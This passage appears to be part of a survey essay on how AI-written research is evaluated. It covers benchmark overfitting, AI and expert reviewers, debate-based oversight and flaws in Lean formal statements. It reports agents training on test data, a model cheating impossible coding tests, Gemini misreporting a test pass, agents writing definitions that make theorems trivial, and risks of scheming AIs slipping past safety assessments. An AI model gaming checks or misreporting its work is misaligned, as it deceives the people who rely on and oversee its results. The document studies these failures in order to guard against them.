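of the truth. For n = 10,000 this is 1.4 percentage points for a single query, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Because m appears inside a logarithm, a large increase in queries adds little error.

When m queries are fixed in advance, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with log m, but it grows in proportion to m when queries depend on earlier answers and are answered with plain averages (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*). With the amount of data held constant, error in the second case can therefore grow with √m.

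In their example, each of n records contains d measurements of pure noise, with a true average of zero. The researcher asks whether each measurement's average in the data is above or below zero, then builds a combined measure, flipping the sign of the measurements whose average was below zero. The combined measure also has a true average of zero, but its average in the data is about 0.8 × √(d/n). Going from 100 measurements to 10,000 makes this false signal ten times larger, while the bound for fixed queries rises by only about a quarter. Only the last query depended on earlier answers, but it added up all the tiny chance deviations from zero.

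Dwork and the same five colleagues also proposed a remedy. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so that no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. A researcher who used both sets to choose 500 variables got a reported accuracy of over 63% on the held-out examples. Their *reusable holdout* prevents this by controlling what the researcher learns:

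1. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it confirms only that, and reveals nothing more about the held-out data.
3. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment this gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the researcher's ideas overfit (fit accidents of the training data) no more than roughly n² times. This is a strong reply to the critics, because people can fix the procedure in advance and it will still work for any strategy of choosing queries. It also defines "wearing out" exactly, as reaching a known number of failures, after which somebody has to collect new data.

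### Image classifiers on new test sets

Ordinary research has no such protection, so according to the theory, its favourite benchmarks should have worn out long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a decade's worth of models on them.

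Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been tuning their models to accidents of the old images. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

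Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they showed that small changes in how people selected the images could move average accuracy by about 14 points. So claims that one model was better than another still held after a decade of reuse, but a claim such as "this model is 83% accurate" had always depended on details of the image selection. The researchers note that their experiment couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

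An analysis of more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle also found little overfitting to reused tests, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of such overfitting. People trying to build good models evidently don't produce the worst case that the mathematics allows.

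### Agents that look for flaws

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for this resilience, and both depend on habits that the test sets did not enforce. Researchers may have reacted only to clear improvements, so that in effect they used the test sets sparingly. They also chose from a narrow range of models, trained in similar ways on the same data, which left few opportunities to fit the test by accident.

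Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI agents have the same habits. Agents built on Claude Opus developed models for eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds, and saw only a score after each attempt. These scores closely tracked the models' results on data the agents never saw. The methods were also simple. A fresh agent, given a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and no access to the test, matched the original within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the score had improved.

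The researchers then gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 such points, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the test examples. Bertran and colleagues designed this as a stress test, and it changed both access and instructions, so it can't separate their effects. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against an imperfect check may learn to exploit its weaknesses, so an agent might do this even without being told to maximise the score.

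Controlling access helps a good deal. One method in the experiments tells the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the agent can receive only about 14 million different sequences of answers by the seventh. The risk of error is then no greater than with 14 million queries fixed in advance, so with 5,000 examples the error stays within 4.7 percentage points. Agents given only this feedback did as well as those that saw full scores.

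Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that a fixed evaluation can keep working as agents run longer. When their agents designed and reported their own evaluations, the agents' average standing against human contestants stalled, at 56.8 out of 100 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the evaluation was fixed in advance and hidden from the agents, their average standing rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The researchers attribute the earlier stall to noisy evaluation rather than true overfitting, but expect that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

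Fresh test sets and similar safeguards protect against a researcher who learns too much about particular examples, but not against a mistake in what the test measures. New images can reveal that a model has memorised the old ones, but a scoring program with a bug that gives full marks to blank answers will still do so on the new images.

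## The case for judging each claim, and how well evaluators do it

A person who read one of those blank answers would see that full marks were wrong, even if nobody had warned them about blank answers. The main attraction of per-claim judgment is that a judge only has to recognise a fault when it appears, while the designer of a fixed check has to imagine it in advance. A judge can also notice that a result answers the wrong question, or weigh evidence that no specification mentions.

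In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to design a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The natural fixed check measures how often the detector gives the right warning. But the agent's early detectors failed, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which left the fixed check with nothing to measure. Viet Nguyen, a researcher who had spent months on the same question, could still judge the paper. A sound argument that the task is impossible might have been worth publishing, but the agent had tried only a few signals before concluding that none could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and gave the paper the lowest possible score.

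### Three kinds of research

Judges have a better record in some kinds of research than in others. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. The essay is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the division applies more widely:

- In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a precise measurement improved, such as a model's score on a benchmark.
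- In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith includes biology and physics here, and also mathematics, because its methods of evaluation are so strong.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle much, so people have to rely on thinking about it. Philosophy and futurism are the main examples.

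Number-go-up work suits a fixed check, but much other research requires judging each claim. Carlsmith is far more optimistic about normal science than about conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and a lot of alignment research is normal science. Other sciences also face evaluation problems, so companies that want to automate them have a reason to pay for solutions. AI agents that can do reliable experiments could also run a huge number of them on evaluation itself, for example to find out which kinds of AI assistance help people spot mistakes. That would make it easier to automate conceptual research later.

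Carlsmith also points out that evaluators can look at the process that produced a piece of work. An agent's record on tasks that people can check is some evidence about its work on tasks they can't. A sound check doesn't depend on who produced a claim, so it doesn't use this evidence.

This optimism has limits. Solutions from other sciences might come too late, and Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could help typical online crowd workers evaluate new string theory. The good record also belongs to whole fields over many decades, so it is weaker evidence of how well one judge will evaluate one new claim. Researchers have only recently started to measure that for AI-written work.

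### Reviewers who had already worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues chose judges who should have been about as good as any available. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

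The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on detecting unfamiliar data scored 1, and the paper on the personas that language models adopt scored 2. The agents had tested their ideas mostly on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples, and the reviewers thought the papers' conclusions didn't follow. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

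Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the main objection to the detection paper doesn't depend on trusting Nguyen, because the failure of six signals doesn't show that a seventh would fail.

Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances, so repeated attempts can get past referees as well as test suites.

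Better reviews took experts days each, which is why the study covered only two papers. As a quicker alternative, the authoring agents could request reviews from a second AI agent, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and its final reviews raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about six failed signals. But it mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and it mostly recommended a weak reject for papers that the experts rejected outright. The authoring agents responded by adding caveats, and neither started over.

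Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally good. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI reviewer could tell good research from bad.

### How often experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that ability more directly by asking AI models which of two research proposals experts would prefer. To find out what experts preferred, they recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The table gives how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair.

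| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so most of these judgments contained almost no information about what another expert would think. Discussion didn't help overall, but it did help identify the more reliable judgments. Researchers who were strongly confident afterwards agreed with the other pair 68% of the time, though only 65 of the 353 comparisons had that level of confidence.

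Baig and colleagues also studied transcripts of the discussions to see why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Conversation can fix these mistakes, but it is less likely to settle different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave (23%), or different views on how much importance, novelty and ease of execution should count (21%).

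The benchmark uses only the clearest cases. In each of its 92 pairs, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. A more standard measure gives 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the expert preferred 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, although they included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at the time on general tests of AI agents.

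With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts rather than which proposal would lead to better research. Still, an AI judge that can't predict the experts' most confident opinions is a poor substitute for those experts.

Some of the models' errors reflected a tendency to favour proposals that answered their prompts well, although the models' instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompts, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Unlike random errors, a bias like this doesn't average out when people ask the same model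 again.

### When judges agree and are wrong

People have biases too, and can share them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even assuming that the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

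The argument starts with a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't say exactly what makes something a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because human approval is then poor evidence that the work is correct.

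They think alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers can't safely observe what they care about. For example, researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply about the AI's behaviour elsewhere.

Sciences can recover from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. But in alignment, an overconfident assessment could cause people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. This weakens Carlsmith's case for optimism, since the good record of normal science depends on later correction. The case still has some force because researchers can safely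 repeat experiments on weaker models, though they can't safely test whether the results hold for a much stronger one.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research could be harder to spot than errors in human research:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that people miss.
2. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it.
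3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their results are more likely to be wrong together.
4. Agents produce much more research, which makes it harder to see how the results depend on each other. Reviewers may also have to hurry.
5. Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

A small example illustrates the first reason. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones, so reviewers catch 10 and miss 10. The errors they catch have fallen by 88% but the errors they miss have fallen by only 44%, so the research has improved by less than the reviewers think.

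Missed errors would increase only if training added subtle errors or agents moved on to harder work. Both are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-written research could contain more errors than human research after review. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they add that many current errors of this sort are relatively easy to catch.

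### Ten studies with the same blind spot

Even if every study is correct, people can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely. If the AI isn't scheming, all ten studies will find nothing. If it is, each study has a 50% chance of missing it. Let m be the probability that all ten miss a scheming AI. After ten studies that found nothing, the probability that the AI is scheming is

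m / (1 + m).

If the studies are independent, m is 1/1,024 and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten studies are certain to miss the scheming. Then m is 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the probability of scheming is 9.2%. Even a thousand studies of the same kind couldn't bring the probability below 9.1%, because they would all miss the scheming if the theory were false.

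Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal the dependence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match. Any two of these three observations are independent, yet the two tosses determine what the third person records. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having an agent select a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But people would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

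One way to train agents for tasks that people judge badly is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but people can't measure how well it carries over if they can't judge the harder tasks. Another is to make the judging easier.

### Asking people fewer questions

Methods of the second kind are called *scalable oversight*. In recursive methods, people break a hard question into easier ones, judge those with AI help, and combine the answers. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Each system can gain by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle the point that decides the dispute.

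Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how little human judgment this could take. They treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can consult, and they count how often the verifier has to consult it. Their goal has two parts:

- The AI arguing for the correct answer shouldn't need much more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone.
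- The number of human judgments the verifier needs should stay constant, however long the computation is.

In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose two AI systems start from the same point and follow the same written instructions through about a million steps, some of which call for a human judgment, but reach different answers. The verifier asks each for its results at the halfway point. If the results match, the first disagreement came later; if they differ, it came earlier. After 20 rounds of halving, only one step is left. Both systems agree on everything before that step, so a person has to judge only what should happen next.

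A longer computation adds rounds of halving, but the person still answers one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model to work on an entire legal contract while showing a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences. Judging each claim would then take much less human effort, although somebody would still have to write good instructions in advance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human answers that vary at random, and they formalised the main theorem of that version in Lean. Random variation is an easier problem than systematic error, though, because asking repeatedly reduces it. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time, but if they are right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A Lean proof can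 confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions about human answers, but not that people meet those assumptions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, which must convince the verifier with no opponent pointing out its errors. Like the earlier work, it covers computations that consult an oracle, so the quality of the oracle's answers still matters.

### The questions that are left

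Irving, who helped write both the 2018 proposal and the 2023 paper, also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, in which Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, researchers often experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. A judge might have to decide how relevant such an experiment is to whether a different, more capable AI is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Breaking up the problem still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

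Their second objection concerns how the answers fit together. Debate works well on a chain of deductions, where one bad step defeats the argument. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain results, and each of the ten studies in the earlier example could be correct. A debater could attack the assumption that they are independent, but a person would have to estimate the chance that all ten share a flaw nobody has identified. In that example, changing that estimate from zero to 10% raises the probability of scheming from 0.1% to 9.2%.

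## Whether people can audit a formal statement without reading the proof

Formal proofs separate the two kinds of judgment unusually cleanly. The kernel checks the proof, and people have to decide whether the statement is *faithful*, that is, whether it means the same as the informal claim it formalizes.

Defenders of fixed checks think people have little left to judge, since a formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof. But even a short statement can be easy to misread, and most errors in formal statements look harmless.

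### How a formal statement goes wrong

The simplest fault is a missing condition. A 1991 olympiad problem is to prove that colouring the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane produces at least 1,991 red points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early Lean version that didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false.

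Some missing conditions do no harm, but even specialists looking for faults can misjudge which ones matter in a statement a few lines long. The same paper lists a textbook exercise on linear maps whose Lean version leaves out the requirement that the space be finite-dimensional, and it wrongly says the theorem fails without this. The theorem holds for every vector space, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees the subspace that the proof needs. Anyone who proves the Lean version has therefore also proved the exercise.

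Conditions can also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can then reach the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics. Another olympiad problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b whose minimal period is N. A Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and every word has period 0 in Lean because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word meets the condition. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof. The fix is to exclude only periods strictly between 0 and N.

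Familiar symbols can have unfamiliar definitions too. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, supplies a value wherever ordinary mathematics leaves an operation undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, for example, and so does taking the square root of −1. Among natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. One benchmark problem concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes N:

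| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, N contains neither 1 nor 2, so N is a proper subset of M. The formal problem is still to prove the original inclusion, which is now false.

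Adding an axiom is an even easier way to spoil a check. Anyone can write `axiom h : P` in a Lean file to declare P true without proof, and a prover can then "prove" P by citing h. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, has a similar effect. If a benchmark marks its unsolved problems with `sorry`, a prover may be able to "solve" a problem by citing the problem itself.

### Terence Tao's exponent

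In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes an example from a collaborative project on prime numbers. The project needed an inequality that contained n^(3/2). GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the inequality into Lean. Tao reviewed the translation, which compiled and "looked" right. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, then proved the Lean version very quickly.

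The error was in the exponent:

1. The informal inequality used ordinary division, so 3/2 meant 1.5.
2. The Lean version treated 3 and 2 as natural numbers.
3. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so 3/2 was 1.
4. The term n^(3/2) was therefore n^1, which is just n.

For n = 10,000, the intended term is 1,000,000 but the formal one is 10,000, so AlphaProof had proved a different inequality. After a contributor pointed this out, Tao approved a corrected statement, removed the proof and opened a new task for the inequality the project needed.

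Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, but also pointed out that AI tools may miss a suspiciously easy or strangely worded lemma that a human formalizer might notice. A person who writes a formal proof also audits the statement, even if nobody planned it, and this check is lost when an AI writes the proof instead.

Tao considered the mistake minor because somebody would eventually have tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project and found that it didn't give them what they needed. This protection depends on the final theorems being stated correctly, because no later step in the project would expose an error in them. People can therefore be less careful about intermediate lemmas if they are strict about the final theorem and every definition it uses.

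### Faults in five benchmarks

Benchmark problems are all final theorems in this sense, since nobody builds on them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 10,318 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks that researchers use to compare theorem provers. The checkers searched for counterexamples, contradictory conditions, axioms and risky arithmetic. When a checker found a division by b, for instance, it tried to prove from the problem's conditions that b isn't 0, and issued a warning only if it failed.

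The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which were mechanically certified as faults. Neither number is an error rate, because many of the 13 versions share problems, so the same fault can appear several times, and a warning about arithmetic may be a false alarm. Half of the certified findings, 199, were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The other 199 are a small number for some 10,000 statements, but the checkers could certify only mechanical faults. They can't detect that a statement covers only half of the original problem. For example, a Lean version of a 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal.

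Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected the statements of 20 problems that faults had made impossible. Two provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved 3 and the other 2. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they came from, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

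The two effects can also cancel. Suppose that 10 problems in a benchmark of 100 are impossible and 10 are trivial by accident, and that a prover solves half of all properly stated problems. It solves 40 of the 80 properly stated problems and all 10 trivial ones, for a score of 50%. It would get the same score on a corrected benchmark, so a reader can't tell from the total that a fifth of the problems are faulty.

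### How faithfully AI models translate

AI models increasingly write the formal statements as well as the proofs. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations of 227 statements from university textbooks were faithful to the originals. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This procedure agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations.

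Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were acceptable to both judges. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges' review, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Lean's error messages were part of the cause. Across different combinations of tools, access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop may produce a statement that compiles but means something different from the original. One original statement required a function to turn every loop into one that can shrink to a point. The agent's Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true.

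Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time. The GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% of each model's statements, compared with 20.7% of those GPT-5.2 wrote without tools. Other AI models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge rejected, and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge's mistakes. In nine cases the judge had given different verdicts on two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

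Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, so it was partly checking its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the two models' overall error rate is unknown. Still, the results suggest that strong models can now translate most textbook statements correctly.

As translators improve, a judge's rejections also become less reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are correct, and people who have seen a dozen false alarms may dismiss a correct rejection.

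People don't always agree on whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it full marks presumably read "inverse" in the ordinary sense.

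### A full audit

A careful audit starts with a target statement that the prover doesn't control. Rute (2025) asked for a tool that would compare a submitted proof with a reference statement written independently of the solution, tested extensively and ideally inspected by hand. Lean's developers later released Comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. According to The Lean Language Reference, it also checks that every definition the statement depends on matches and that the proof uses only approved axioms.

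The list of axioms that a Lean theorem depends on normally contains Lean's three standard axioms. The list matters because Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved when a lemma it relies on is unfinished. In that case, the list includes `sorryAx`, which marks the gap.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, carried out an unusually thorough audit of this kind. MIP* = RE is a theorem about a verifier who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. It implies that such a verifier can check any true claim that a computer program eventually stops. The proof relies on a test of whether two provers' answers come from a single polynomial of low degree. An error in the analysis of an earlier version of the test had affected the original proof, which made the replacement a natural choice for formalization.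 AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean, and the project took 63 days. The audit had four parts:

1. The team exported the main theorem and all its definitions into a single file that relied only on Mathlib.
2. Comparator confirmed that the agents' library proved exactly that theorem.
3. The team checked that the proof used only the three standard axioms.
4. One of the mathematicians who wrote the original paper read the theorem with the team, and they followed its definitions down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and unwanted conditions.

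The target file came from the agents' own library after the proof was finished, so it wasn't the independent reference that Rute wanted. Comparator could show that the theorem people read was the theorem the agents had proved, but any error in the library's statement would also have been in the target. Nearly all the evidence that the statement is faithful therefore comes from people reading it.

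That reading took more than matching symbols, because the formal theorem deliberately differs from the published one. The paper requires a whole number k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the polynomial's degree. The formal version requires k to be at least 400md and greater than 0. With m = 10 and d = 3, the minimum rises from 30 to 12,000. Agents working on the proof had found that it failed under the printed conditions. An auditor who insisted on the original wording would have rejected the corrected theorem, so someone had to understand which differences were corrections.

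### Careless work with valid proofs

Formal verification researchers Dougherty and von Hippel argue in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* that formal methods don't eliminate careless work. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write tests. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. Similarly, a model asked for a proof can simplify a program and verify the simpler version, even though the bugs were in the parts it removed. A careless definition can also make a theorem trivial.

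Proof assistants can also have loopholes. ACL2, an older system than Lean, has a feature for bypassing its safeguards, which can be used to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Developers of another system, Agda, recorded 83 bugs that allowed proofs of false statements, 9 of which were still open when they were counted. A prover under pressure to succeed might find such a bug and use it to prove anything.

Defenders replied in the comments that proof assistants are still much closer to secure than other systems, and that the loopholes reflect a lack of engineering effort rather than a fundamental obstacle. One commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are at least accidental rather than manipulation, and later pointed to Comparator. Dougherty and von Hippel's side accepted most of this, and their work includes helping people write and validate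 specifications.

The criticism is right about statements but increasingly out of date about proofs. Comparator addresses much of the complaint about loopholes, because when it runs several kernels, a bug in one isn't enough to get an invalid proof accepted. It doesn't help with the sorting program, because it accepts the target statement as given. Writing that statement by hand doesn't solve the problem either, since people forget conditions too.

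### Definitions make the audit longer

The length of a proof has little effect on how much people must read. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of about 2.8 million lines, some 22 times as long as the library for the polynomial test. The theorem says that any three-dimensional space is equivalent to a three-dimensional sphere if it is finite in extent, has no edge and allows every loop to shrink to a point. The target statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, so a reader who trusts those has very little left to check. The statement for the polynomial test relies on new definitions of the provers' strategies, the test and the way errors accumulate, so readers have more to check even though the proof is far shorter.

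A simple model shows why the number of definitions matters. Let D be the number of new definitions behind a statement, and let q be the chance that any one of them has a fault that survives the audit. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − q)ᴰ.

With q at 0.5%, this is about 5% for 10 definitions and 39% for 100, regardless of the proof's length. Definitions that build on each other are harder to read, because an auditor can't understand one without understanding those it depends on.

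Famous conjectures therefore make the best candidates for this kind of check. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguished them from ordinary lemmas in new papers. Many people can scrutinise the formal version of a well-known problem before anyone solves it, but Chow thinks an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a new lemma matches the paper, even with a helpful author.

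In the Poincaré project, mathematicians reviewed formal statements as the work progressed. They checked the Lean statement for each of roughly 90 milestones in two passes. They first compared the written version with the mathematical sources, then inspected the fully expanded version that Lean produces, which can reveal conditions that the written one leaves implicit. The agents weren't allowed to change these statements. Mathematicians still had to correct some of them after the agents tried to prove them and faults emerged.

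### When an AI writes the definitions

An AI that can choose the definitions can choose ones that make a theorem true. In the MIP* = RE project, one lemma equated a sum over the edges of a graph with a formula. An early version defined the sum as the formula, so there was nothing left to prove. Another lemma was supposed to construct a measurement, but its first version assumed the measurement existed. By 29 April the library had only one `sorry` left and looked almost finished, but 114 of its 283 planned statements were still incomplete. When the team restored the proper statements, the number of `sorry`s rose to ten before falling to zero.

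The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives an even simpler example. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether a conjecture C is true. The solver has to define an answer A and prove that C holds exactly when A does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can define A as C itself. The theorem then states that C holds exactly when C does, which takes one line to prove. Lean's developers conclude that whenever a solver supplies a definition, a person or another verifier must also check that definition.

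Sometimes the library has no suitable definition. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to settle open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that Mathlib covers only partly. Where a proof needed geometry that Mathlib can't yet express, they wrote the missing facts into the theorem as explicit conditions. Anyone relying on such a theorem must judge both what its terms mean and whether those facts are true.

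The researchers also had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the original problem. This caught two real errors in earlier drafts, and the final versions of all 13 statements passed. But two of the 13 answered questions the researchers had worded badly. In one, the model could set a quantity to zero, and the equation it had to satisfy then imposed no real condition. The Lean statements were faithful to the questions as written, so comparing them with those questions could not reveal the fault.

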